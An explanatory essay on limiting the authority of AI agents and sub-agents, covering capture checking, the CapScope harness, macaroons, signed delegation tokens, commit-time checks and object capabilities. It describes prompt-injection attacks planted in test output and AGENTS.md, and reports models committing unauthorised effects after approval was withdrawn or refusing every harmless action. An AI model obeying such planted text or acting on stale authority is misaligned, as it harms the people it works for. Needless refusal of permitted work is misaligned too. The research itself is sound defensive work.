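Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking, which tracks references in types. If a function writes to a file f, the compiler includes f in the function's type, and a function whose type lists no references cannot cause effects. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to code that models write. Its system, TACIT, compiles each piece of code in a safe subset of Scala before running it. The subset excludes features, such as unchecked type casts, that would let a program hide a reference from the compiler.

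An agent that needs files requests access to one directory for a block of code. The compiler rejects code that carries that access out of the block, even inside a function to be called later. This is stricter than Landlock, which does not cover files already open.

Odersky and colleagues say that a parent agent can grant a sub-agent a subset of its own capabilities, and that the compiler would reject any sub-agent code that exceeds that subset. In the shop, the coordinating agent could give a sub-agent the references for orders and refunds but keep the one for email. The rule follows naturally from the type system, but they leave a full evaluation with several agents to future work.

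Their security experiments concern secrets instead. Each model went through 131 trials in a sample project that contained API keys and confidential documents. The trials used planted instructions, direct requests for the secrets and attempts at impersonation. With the secrets in a type that only effect-free functions may process, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any. Without that protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of the trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Working under the type system did little to reduce the agents' performance. On customer service tasks they did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way, and on a set of programming problems MiniMax M2.5 fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

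*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research group, supports nested agent calls. An agent call is a gap in a Scala program that a model fills with code when execution reaches it. The code may use any name visible at that point, so with capture checking switched on, the visible names are the agent's permissions. The code may also contain further agent calls.

A nested call in LACUNA sees more names than its parent did, because it can also use the variables that the parent's code has introduced so far. These variables don't add authority, because the parent's code could create them only with the authority it already had. For example, if the parent opens a file and stores the reference in a variable, the sub-agent can use that variable, but the parent could already reach the file. The sub-agent therefore can't have more authority than its parent, but by default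 it doesn't have less either. A developer who wants a narrower sub-agent has to place the call where fewer capabilities are visible.

Checking code before it runs avoids the partial effects that stopping it halfway can leave behind. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. When an ETAS monitor refuses a request at run time, the program stops but any earlier commits remain. For example, the shop might already have sent an email promising a refund before the runtime blocks the payment.

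Rejections are fairly common but add little overhead. On a web research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of what the model wrote, with an average of 0.7 retries per question. On 392 customer service tasks, LACUNA solved 76.0%, about the same as an ordinary agent.

All these guarantees cover only the compiled code. Odersky and colleagues note that if an agent starts an external program, Scala does not limit what that program does, so the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands. They recommend keeping that list short and adding an operating-system sandbox as a second barrier. A sub-agent on another company's server raises the same problem, because the caller's compiler cannot check its code.

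## Passing narrower authority to sub-agents at run time

When a sub-agent runs as a separate process, no compiler checks its code together with its caller's, so software outside both agents has to store each agent's limits and check every tool call against them. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) build this check into the harness, the program that runs an agent's loop and carries out its tool calls. Their system, CapScope, gives each coding agent its own list of permissions and keeps the lists where no model can read or edit them.

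In their main example, a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. An orchestrating agent has one sub-agent, the runner, run the tests and another, the patcher, edit the source code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice that the project's signing key has changed, with a new value to write into src/auth/keys.py. The attacker knows the new key, so if an agent obeys, the attacker can forge logins. A list of forbidden files would probably not include keys.py, because it is an ordinary source file. The patcher needs to write source files, but the runner, which reads the notice, does not.

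### Mint, Derive and Invoke

A permission in CapScope combines a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) with a scope. For example, a write permission for src/ covers every file under that folder. The harness resolves symbolic links and ".." before it compares paths, so a path cannot lead out of the folder unnoticed. It also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the test program pytest does not cover a second command added after it. Bouras and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, but they differ from the unforgeable references that Hardy preferred because the model still names files as plain text and the harness looks up whether the model may access them.

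The Mint rule creates authority. Before any agent reads the project, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into the delegation ceiling, the most authority any agent in the session may receive. The harness then freezes the ceiling.

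The Derive rule sets a sub-agent's permissions. The calling agent requests a set C′, and the harness computes

C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}

Here D is the ceiling for that caller's grants, and c′ ⪯ c means that both permissions have the same type of effect and c accepts everything c′ accepts. The sub-agent starts with a new store that holds only C″. In the example, the runner's store lets it read the tests and run pytest. The store contains no write permission, although the ceiling includes one.

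Derive drops a request that doesn't fit within the ceiling, whereas the intersection formula would trim it to fit. In the shop, if the caller requested refunds of up to £500 under a £200 ceiling, the complaints agent would be able to refund nothing under Derive and up to £200 under the intersection formula. Both rules are safe, but under Derive an agent may be unable to do its work if its caller requests too much authority for it.

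The Invoke rule applies to every tool call. The harness carries out the call only if a permission in the calling agent's own store covers it. Otherwise it blocks the call and sends the model a refusal.

Injected text cannot expand an agent's authority, because the ceiling is fixed before the agent reads the text and only the harness can change the stores. The text can lead an agent to request a forbidden write, but Invoke blocks it. It can also lead an agent to request a broad grant for a sub-agent, but Derive removes whatever lies outside the ceiling. A user may approve an extra permission during a task, which counts as a new Mint, but the model cannot approve its own request.

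The orchestrator is a partial exception to the rule that a callee gets no more than its caller. Its tool calls go through its own store, which may be read-only, but only the task's ceiling limits its grants, so it can give the patcher a write permission that it lacks itself. The first boundary in the chain, B₀, is therefore the ceiling, not the orchestrator's store. From the next level down, each agent's own store limits what it can pass on. The orchestrator has authority over source files without permission to write them, which is useful because it reads much of the untrusted text.

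### Attacks on the harness

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects with one bug each. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The instruction asked for something that could be normal in another task, such as running a project script. Every run used the same orchestrator, runner, patcher and verifier, all driven by qwen3.5-flash. They ran each combination of project, place and four kinds of permission three times, for a total of 300 runs.

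| Permissions | Attack took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The third row is the most informative comparison. That policy was also in place before any agent read the planted text, and it excluded actions the task didn't need, but it had to let every agent take any action that one of them needed. Most of the drop from 33 attacks to 3 therefore seems to come from giving the agents different permissions. The model was still easy to mislead under CapScope and requested the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs.

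All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than its subtask needs, or that injected text can influence how the orchestrator writes the subtask, which affects the permissions its sub-agent receives. In either case, the permissions stayed within the ceiling, which is a firm limit, but the narrowing below it depends partly on a model that may have read the attack.

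CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out a write that the repair needed. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit, but it never reached the patcher. The other three had passing tests but ran into the 15-minute time limit. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, agents kept trying after a refusal. This accounted for part of the extra time, and a person watching could have stopped them.

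These were small repairs with a single model, so a ceiling that someone has to predict may hinder larger jobs more. CapScope also leaves gaps that need an operating-system sandbox. Pytest runs the project's own code, which can have effects the harness never checks, and a permitted search command can read files outside an agent's read permission.

### Macaroons

CapScope depends on one harness that holds every agent's store. If the complaints agent and the payment service run at different companies, they don't share a harness, so the request has to carry the authority in a form that the payment service can check.

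*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential, the macaroon, designed for this situation on the web. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions, called caveats, but cannot remove them. The design relies on HMAC, which computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Someone without the key cannot feasibly compute the code or work out the key from it.

Suppose the payment service has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with a random number N and the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, N). Each new caveat uses the previous signature as its key:

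s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ £200")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order = kettle order")

The payment service adds the first caveat and gives the macaroon to the coordinating agent. That agent adds the second and passes N, both caveats and s₂ to the complaints agent, but not s₁. The complaints agent would need s₁ to remove the restriction to the kettle order, and it cannot compute s₁ from s₂. It could add a third caveat, such as an expiry time, before passing the macaroon to another tool.

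When a refund request arrives, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signature it received. It then tests the request against every caveat and refuses it if any fails. If the complaints agent added "amount ≤ £500", nothing would change, because the £200 caveat would still apply. Nobody has to compare one caveat with another, so caveats can contain any condition that the service can test. Landlock's layers narrow authority in the same way.

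A caveat can also require proof from a third party. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, someone emails a link to a private picture, and the link works only for people who can prove they belong to a group at an unrelated service. Likewise, the shop could require proof that a fraud-checking service had approved a refund.

The main drawback of macaroons is that only a service with the secret key can verify them, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. A basic macaroon also works for anyone who has a copy, unless its caveats restrict who can use it. This is a particular problem for agents because their credentials may pass through prompts, tool results and messages that other programs can read.

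### Chains of signed tokens

Several 2026 proposals use public-key signatures instead, which anyone can verify without being able to forge them. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) builds on OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual draft to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, and it has no standing as a standard. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, describes a similar design and hopes to merge the two. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose another format for recording a chain of delegations.

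In Niyikiza's design, a token lists the tools an agent may use, conditions on their arguments, an expiry time and the holder's public key. The holder can create a child token without contacting the original issuer. The holder signs the child with its own private key and includes the next holder's public key and a hash of the parent token. The hash ties the child to that parent, so an agent with tokens for two tasks cannot present a child from the first task as part of the second.

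The last holder signs each tool call, including the arguments. The receiving service gets the whole chain and needs only the original issuer's public key to verify it. The service applies the last token's conditions to the call, so it must also check that no token in the chain is broader than its parent. Otherwise, a complaints agent with a £200 token could sign a child token for £5,000.

The check depends on the kind of condition:

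| Condition | Parent allows | Acceptable child | Unacceptable child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of values | reports Q3 and Q4 | report Q3 | reports Q3 and Q5 |
| Amount | up to £200 | up to £50 | up to £500, or no maximum |
| Path | /data/reports | /data/reports/2026 | /data/reports/../payroll |
| Expiry | until 15:00 | until 14:30 | until 15:30 |

Every value in a child token's set must also appear in its parent's set. The child's maximum amount can be no higher than the parent's, and its minimum no lower. The child can expire no later than the parent. If every link in the chain passes these checks, the induction argument for nested calls applies to the whole chain, so the last token cannot allow anything that the first did not.

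Paths need more care because the unacceptable path in the table begins with the exact text of its parent. Niyikiza's example path rule resolves every ".." and then compares the paths folder by folder, so it also rejects /data/reports-private, a different folder whose name starts the same way. One condition in Asor's draft requires only that a value begin with a given string. A developer who used it for file paths would have to guard against ".." and similarly named folders separately.

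Leaving out a condition can also widen a token. Asor requires a child to keep every kind of limit its parent has, since a missing maximum means no maximum. Niyikiza has a stricter rule. If the parent restricts any of a tool's arguments, the child must list exactly the same arguments, because the service rejects any argument missing from a restricted tool's list. A child that added a "currency" argument to the refund tool would permit calls that its parent forbids.

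Neil, a reviewer on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, pointed out that a parent token stays valid after a child token is created from it. If a sub-agent replayed a parent token it had seen, a service would reject it, because both drafts require the sender to prove possession of the private key that belongs to the last token. The parent token's rightful holder keeps its broader authority, just as a caller does in any nested call.

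If an attacker steals the private key as well, the token works until it expires or someone revokes it. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens used to carry out actions, and a list of revoked tokens. But a service that works offline may have an old copy of that list and accept a revoked token. The draft's September revision, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), presents offline checking as a complement to an online server with immediate revocation.

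### Why free-form conditions are hard to check

The first version of Niyikiza's draft, from March 2026, used wildcard patterns in its examples, such as "\*public\*" for any search that contains the word "public". The June version's core conditions don't include such patterns. Before accepting a child's pattern, a service must verify that every text matching that pattern also matches the parent's. It can't do this by testing each text, because there are infinitely many.

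A person can easily compare some conditions. "\*public filings\*" is narrower than "\*public\*", because any text that contains the longer phrase also contains the shorter word. "\*pub\*lic\*" is not narrower, because it also matches "pub licences". Conditions can be much more complicated, and if developers could write them in a general programming language, no procedure could compare them correctly in every case.

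Niyikiza's June draft lets developers register new kinds of condition if each comes with a comparison procedure. The procedure must always finish, give the same answer in every implementation and never accept a child that is broader than its parent. It may reject some children that are narrower, which is inconvenient but safe. A service that doesn't recognise a condition must refuse the call.

A service doesn't need to compare conditions if it applies every condition in the chain to the actual call, as it does with macaroons. Biscuit, a later token format, combines this approach with public-key signatures, but its conditions are in a logic language, so every service needs software to evaluate them. The advantage of Niyikiza's method is that anyone with the chain can confirm that authority only narrowed, even before an agent makes a call. The simple conditions are probably enough for refunds,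 file access and expiry times.

### From the call to the commit

A valid token shows that someone granted the authority, but the grant may be out of date when the effect commits. Suppose the shop's owner approves the £60 refund, then learns that the kettle has arrived and withdraws her approval while the complaints agent is still writing to the customer. If the runtime computed the boundary at the start of the call, that boundary still includes the refund.

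Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for approval failures that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection gives examples of the problem but is not a measure of how common it is.

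Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment of commit. An effect may commit only if a live grant covers that exact effect, the facts behind the grant still hold, any required earlier steps are complete, and nobody has cancelled that branch of the work. All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 is live but covers version 7 of a support ticket, while approval 4 covered version 8, the current version, until its owner revoked it. A program that checked separately for a live approval and a current version would allow a change to version 8, although no live approval covers it.

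The check and the effect must also be atomic, so that nothing can happen between them. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised cases. Rechecking the resource shortly before the write still allowed nine of the unauthorised effects, including every case where authority disappeared just after the check. An atomic check of all the evidence blocked all 12 unauthorised effects and allowed every authorised one. The result was the same with or without CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for finding one complete set of evidence, so the essential part is the check inside the service.

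Santos-Grueiro tested whether a model could do this job, running 54 synthetic tasks under five conditions with five models, for 1,350 executions in all. Nothing changed in one condition, and something changed in each of the other four, such as an approval expiring. The model saw the result of a validity check and then had to commit or abort.

| Model | Committed despite a warning | Committed in clean cases |
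|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. Most of the models respected the warnings but also rejected many harmless actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every harmless action. The test was artificial because the models had no chance to check again.

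A second study gave the agents 18 tasks and ordinary tools, with a prompt that allowed changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. When authority changed without notice, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Sonnet each completed between 25 and 34 of 36 runs by causing an unauthorised effect. In some of those runs, no tool could have revealed the change. With a prompt notice, the number fell to one for GPT and none for Sonnet, but only to 10 for Gemma and 15 for Qwen. A model that always obeys notices can still cause an unauthorised effect if the notice arrives after its last check.

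An agent can continue its task after a refusal at the commit. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish to a production site after someone had silently withdrawn approval. The protected service refused all 12, and in 11 cases the agent then published, as its instructions suggested, to a test site for which it had separate approval. In 12 comparable runs without a check on the grant, the agent published to production every time.

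Approvals and payments often belong to different services, which cannot easily act in one atomic step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a permit for one exact effect that works once and soon expires. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step as the payment. If the owner withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the refund can still happen until the reservation expires. CommitGate itself accounted for less than a millisecond, on average, of a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

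Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, uses a similar single-use permit. When the system approves an action, it computes a code from the exact action, the current authorisation state and a one-time number. At commit time, it derives that state again and refuses the action if anything relevant differs. An early version also compared the approval record's internal identifier. This blocked legitimate actions whenever another program regenerated an equivalent record, so Shu changed the check to compare what the record permits.

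Shu tested this on 10,302 proposed actions, of which 4,403 became invalid between approval and commit. Checking only at approval time let all 4,403 through. Checking only that the action was unchanged let 2,665 through, and checking only the authorisation state let 1,719 through. The full check stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

On CONTINUITY, a test suite from another research group, Shu's method still committed invalid effects in 25% of 2,560 attacks, while CONTINUITY's own system committed none. A check at commit time can only catch changes in the facts it is set to examine, and the suite includes facts that Shu's method does not record, such as where some of the data came from. Shu also reports a 44.5% rate of invalid effects for a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's approach, but Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and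 final check.

Shu's check for stale authority also doesn't replace a narrow boundary, because an agent can pass it while misusing authority that is still valid. On 2,847 AgentDojo episodes with planted instructions, the attack success rate was 1.6% both with and without the check.

### Two children and one budget

Effects can exceed a limit on their total even if each one is authorised when it happens. Suppose the coordinating agent may refund a total of £200 today. It starts two complaints agents and gives each the same £200 limit. Neither grant is broader than the parent's, so every check in the token drafts would accept them. Each agent then refunds £200, and the shop pays out £400.

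The intersection formula applies to sets of single effects, but a budget restricts a whole sequence of them. Let Q be the set of all payment sequences that add up to £200 or less. Each of the two agents' sequences is in Q, but the combined sequence is not. Comparing each child with its parent can't reveal this, because the total exceeds £200 only when the children's payments are added together.

Niyikiza says that the tokens do not restrict how many times an agent uses a right. Asor likewise leaves it to the issuing system to limit how many children a parent creates. The coordinating agent could divide the budget and give each child £100. The children would not need to communicate, but one with a justified £150 refund would have to refuse it even if the other had spent nothing. This approach also relies on the parent to divide the budget correctly, since a misled parent could sign ten tokens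 for £100 each and all of them would pass.

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, instead checks each payment against a joint history of what all the agents have already spent. If h is that history, the payments still allowed are

Q/h = {σ : hσ ∈ Q}

where hσ is the history followed by a new sequence of payments σ. The difference appears as soon as both agents start paying:

| Requested payment | Separate £200 limits | One joint history |
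|---|---|---|
| Agent A, £120 | paid, A has £80 left | paid, £80 left for both |
| Agent B, £60 | paid, B has £140 left | paid, £20 left for both |
| Agent B, £100 | paid, B has £40 left | refused |
| Agent A, £20 | paid, A has £60 left | paid, nothing left |
| Total | £300 | £200 |

Matoi combines this with current authority. If S is the authority that the task requested, L the authority granted at the start and Rₜ[h] what the runtime permits at time t after history h, the remaining boundary is

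Bₜ[h] = (S/h) ∩ (L/h) ∩ Rₜ[h]

This is still an intersection, but the system recomputes it at each commit. So the owner can tighten the limit halfway through a task, and the agents cannot rely on the earlier, wider one.

If both agents read that £80 is left and each then pays £80, the shop overspends even though the joint history was correct when they read it. To prevent this, the service must check the budget, deduct the amount and make the payment in one atomic step. Wang proves by induction on the history that no payment then exceeds the limits in force when it commits. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service, that the service carries out exactly the payment it checked, and that all payments and changes of authority share a single order.

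A shop that pays through an outside bank cannot fully meet these assumptions, because its own records and the bank's do not change in one step. Matoi can reserve the money before sending the request. If the bank's reply is lost, it keeps the amount reserved and does not resend the payment until it knows what happened. This avoids paying twice but may delay other refunds. Withdrawing authority cannot recall a request already sent to the bank.

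Wang's working versions support only a single numeric total and a limited set of effects, so they are far from a general system for budgets. The joint history also loses the main convenience of the token drafts, which is that a service can verify a chain of tokens on its own. To enforce a shared total, the service needs an up-to-date record of what every other agent has used.

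## How object capabilities confine a callee

Nearly all the systems described so far derive a callee's limit from its caller's. In an object-capability system, a callee can instead do whatever its references allow, and it may hold references that its caller has never had.

Miller and Shapiro describe a system in which programs can affect each other only by sending messages through capabilities, the unforgeable references that Hardy preferred. A program can get a reference in three ways. Its creator may supply one when the program starts, another program may pass one in a message or a reply, or the program may create a new object and receive the only reference to it.

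Sending a message also requires a reference to the recipient, so Alice can introduce Bob to Carol only if she already has references to both. If no path of references connects two groups of programs, no program can ever introduce them.

Supporters of object capabilities treat access control as part of ordinary program design. Programmers already hide a module's data from code that doesn't need it. Miller and Shapiro extend this practice to authority, so that a program receives only the references its work requires. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) starts from a related concern that separately written programs may interfere destructively when they should cooperate.

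### Two kinds of call in the first design

*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 book on capability machines, traces the word "capability" to an operating system that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT designed on paper in 1966. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each process, and the process selects a capability by its position in the list. Position 3 may refer to a file in one list and a printer in another, so a process gains nothing by learning which positions another process uses.

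The same arrangement would suit language models, which produce only text and so cannot hold an unforgeable reference. A harness could keep each agent's list of references and let the model write "use reference 3". Planted text might cause the model to write a different number, but that number could only select a reference already in the agent's list.

Dennis and Van Horn provided two ways to run another program with different rights. In one, a process creates an "inferior sphere" that starts with an empty capability list. The parent can then copy in only capabilities it already has, with the same or fewer rights, which is the narrowing rule in modern terms. This was useful for debugging because a faulty program could not destroy files that its parent had withheld.

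The other way is to call a protected procedure. The caller needs a capability to enter the procedure and passes one more capability as an argument, which can be a directory of capabilities. The procedure runs with its creator's capability list plus that argument. Apart from what the argument grants, neither the caller nor the procedure can access the other's objects.

Let E be the references that a callee already holds when a call arrives, A the references that the caller passes, and N any that the callee gains by creating objects. While handling the call, the callee can use

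E ∪ A ∪ N

A is always a subset of what the caller holds, because a caller can't pass on a reference it lacks. In an inferior sphere, E contains only what the parent put there, so the callee has nothing its parent lacks except new objects. In a protected procedure, however, E may contain anything the procedure's creator had, including references the caller lacks.

A caller sometimes needs to call an object that has permissions the caller lacks. For example, a bank customer might have a reference to a payments object, which lets him move money out of his own account. The payments object has a reference to the ledger because every transfer changes it. The customer must never have permission to edit the ledger directly, but he has some authority over it because each of his calls causes an edit. The bank relies on the payments object's code to keep that authority small.

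Strict narrowing prevents a callee from using authority that its caller lacks. A bank's payments object would lose access to the ledger whenever a customer called it, unless the bank gave every customer the right to edit the ledger.

The first working system with these operations, a timesharing system on MIT's PDP-1 computer, also let a service issue several versions of its entry capability, each containing a different number, which the service received whenever that version was called. A bank could use the number to give each customer a reference to one account. The number had six bits, so one service could distinguish only 64 objects, though the machine had just five terminals.

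### Wrappers that pass on less

A capability gives full and permanent use of its object, which is often more than a caller wants to hand over. Suppose the shop's coordinating agent has a reference to a payments object that can issue refunds and pay suppliers. It can create a wrapper, a small object that keeps the powerful reference to itself and forwards only some messages. In Python, a wrapper for refunds might look like this:

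```python
def limited_refunds(payments, budget):
    left = budget
    active = True

    def refund(order, amount):
        nonlocal left
        if not active or not 0 < amount <= left:
            raise PermissionError("refused")
        left = left - amount
        payments.refund(order, amount)

    def revoke():
        nonlocal active
        active = False

    return refund, revoke
```

The coordinating agent calls limited_refunds with a budget of £200, gives refund to the complaints agent and keeps revoke. The complaints agent can issue refunds totalling up to £200, but it cannot pay suppliers, because the wrapper has no function for that. After the coordinating agent calls revoke, the complaints agent still has its reference, but every refund fails. A tool that had received the reference from the complaints agent would lose its access too.

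The wrapper also makes it simple for two agents to share a budget. If the coordinating agent gives both complaints agents the same refund function, their payments come out of one total. If the agents run at the same time, the check and the deduction must still happen in one atomic step, as in Matoi.

The complaints agent could put a second wrapper, with a £50 budget, around the first. A refund would then have to pass both checks, so a chain of wrappers that only filter messages gives the same result as the intersection formula. As with macaroons, nobody has to compare one limit with another.

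Python would not enforce any of this, because a callee can look inside a function and extract the payments object. The guarantee needs either a language that keeps a function's variables private, such as E, which Miller and Shapiro use for their examples, or an operating system that runs the two programs separately.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) credits the switch-off technique to David Redell's 1974 work and uses it to answer the common objection that nobody can take back a capability they have given away. The paper concedes that the holder keeps the capability, but switching off the wrapper removes the access it gave.

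Wrappers make audits harder. Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that the list would omit anyone who reached the object through a wrapper. In the shop, a list of the programs that hold the payments object would leave out the complaints agent, even though it decided on refunds.

### How a customer can check a program it did not write

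A caller may also want to know that a callee cannot send the caller's data elsewhere. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can read only the files it needs, it may leak their contents to its owner. It could store the data until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the changes in speed.

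Under Lampson's remedy, if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust the second program or confine it too. The restriction passes down the chain of calls, much as a narrowing boundary does, but it applies to information rather than authority. Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls, so an agent that stores notes about one customer and reads them while serving another would not meet this requirement.

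With object capabilities, a program that has no reference leading outside has no ordinary way to send anything there. But a customer may have difficulty finding out which references a supplier put into a program. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the solution with Max, who sells Cassie a calculator program. If Max gave her a calculator that was already running, it might hold a reference back to him. Instead, he puts his code into a factory, a small program that they both trust. The factory stores only his code, as plain text. When Cassie requests a calculator, the factory starts one with only the references she supplies.

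Cassie only needs to check that the factory carries a mark that nobody else can produce, which shows it is genuine. She doesn't have to read Max's code. Each new calculator's E comes entirely from her, so the calculator starts with only what she chose to give it. If its only memory and outlets are ones she provided, she can enter her accounts without worrying that they will reach Max.

KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy helped build, used factories for this purpose, and the real ones could contain references as well as code. The KeyKOS patent, *Computer security system*, says a factory has "an ascertainable set of non-sensory keys", where "key" means a capability. These are roughly the keys through which a new program could affect something outside itself. The patent's "hole comparator" examines these openings, so a customer can learn what they are before running the program.

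In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber formally verified the confinement mechanism of EROS, a later system of the same kind. Miller and colleagues cite this result as proof that a capability system can enforce confinement if it controls how capabilities are passed separately from how data is passed.

An attack that W. E. Boebert published in 1984 shows why capabilities must be kept separate from data. Bob may read a secret file and a public file, but he may write only to the secret one. Alice, who may write to the public file, stores her capability for doing so in the file itself. Bob reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the public file. The attack works if a capability is just a string of bits, but it fails in systems such as KeyKOS and EROS, where permission to read data from a file does not include permission to take capabilities out of it.

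Boebert's attack is a practical concern for agents, because they mostly communicate in text and can pass on a basic macaroon in a message. The public-key tokens described earlier are safer, but their holder can still sign a child token for any recipient whose public key it has. A harness that keeps references in its own lists can block such transfers.

A factory does not help confine an agent already running on another company's server, for the same reason that Cassie could not have trusted a running calculator. Even an agent that the shop starts itself usually needs a connection to a hosted model. The model's provider receives everything in the prompt, so the shop has to trust that provider, in Lampson's terms.

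Miller and Shapiro's model does not cover covert signals, such as changes in a computer's speed. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what the confined program sends through such channels, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. He accepted that this could take substantial resources and that some customers would prefer to tolerate a small leak.

### Callbacks, replies and leaks

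| | Narrowing boundary | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the callee | its caller's boundary and its own declaration | the references it was created with, received or made |
| Whether it can do more than its caller | no | yes, if its creator gave it more |
| A callback from the caller | runs inside the callee's boundary | runs with its own references |
| A reference in the callee's reply | works only within the caller's boundary | adds to what the caller can do |
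| Information leaks | blocked where sending is an effect outside the boundary | blocked where no reference leads out |
| Largest possible refund | stated in the root's boundary | found by following references and reading code |

A callback is a function that a caller passes to a callee. Suppose the complaints agent has no right to send email, but the coordinating agent gives it a function that emails the customer whose complaint it is handling. Under strict narrowing, the callback is a nested call made by the complaints agent, so the email fails. With capabilities, the email succeeds because the function contains the coordinating agent's email reference. The complaints agent can choose the wording but not the recipient. ETAS does something similar by suspending a callee's monitors while a caller's handler runs.

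The narrowing rule handles tool replies more safely than object capabilities alone. If the refund tool mistakenly returns its live connection to the payment account, a coordinating agent in a pure capability system can do whatever that connection allows. A runtime that checks every commit would still limit the coordinating agent to £200 per refund, whichever reference it used.

Neither rule prevents a reply from misleading its reader, but capabilities make it easy to build a narrower channel. Miller and Shapiro connect two programs through two small objects, one that only accepts whole numbers and one that only reads them out. In the shop, the complaints agent could report a proposed refund this way. The figure might be wrong, but the coordinating agent would not receive an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger.

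The last row of the table is probably the strongest argument for choosing narrowing over capabilities. With capabilities, the shop's owner has to find every program that holds the payments object, including those her staff did not start from the coordinating agent. She then has to decide how far she trusts each wrapper's code, which is often short but which somebody must read.

### Hardy's compiler under both rules

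In one of Miller and Shapiro's examples, a Unix user copies a file by typing "cp foo.txt bar.txt". The cp program receives the two names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. If the user types "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" instead, the shell opens both files and passes them to cat. The result is the same, but cat could do its job with access to only those two files.

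The cp program depends on ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that open automatically for anyone deemed worthy, so the visitor doesn't choose a key. Hardy's compiler also depended on ambient authority. Its statistics file was called STAT, and the billing file it overwrote was called BILL.

| Attempted write | Tymshare's system | Strict narrowing | Capabilities |
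|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics to STAT | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Debugging output to the user's own file | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Debugging output to BILL | succeeds | fails | fails |

Strict narrowing blocks writes to both STAT and BILL, because the user could not write to either. In Miller and colleagues' simplified version, BILL is the compiler's own file for billing records, so strict narrowing would stop the compiler from recording any charges.

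Hardy's capability solution gives the compiler a reference to STAT, and the user has to supply a second reference for the debugging output. Typing the name "BILL" no longer works, because a name is only text and the user has no reference to BILL to pass. If a billing clerk who has one passes it, the compiler will overwrite the file, but the clerk could have overwritten it without the compiler.

Capabilities also protect the user from the compiler better than narrowing does. Hardy observed that anyone who ran a program on Tymshare's system gave it all of their authority, which made hidden malicious programs possible. Under the intersection formula, a compiler that declared "write files" could still damage every file its user could write. With capabilities, it would receive access to only one output file. A narrowing system could do as well only if its boundaries named individual files and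 the caller set a new boundary for each run.

Even with capabilities, the compiler's safety depends on how its programmers write it. In the simplified story, the compiler holds one reference to BILL for its charges and receives another from the user for debugging. Miller and colleagues say that it avoids confusion as long as it uses each reference for its intended purpose. They compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring to open a locked door. Such a program could still use the wrong capability on someone else's behalf.

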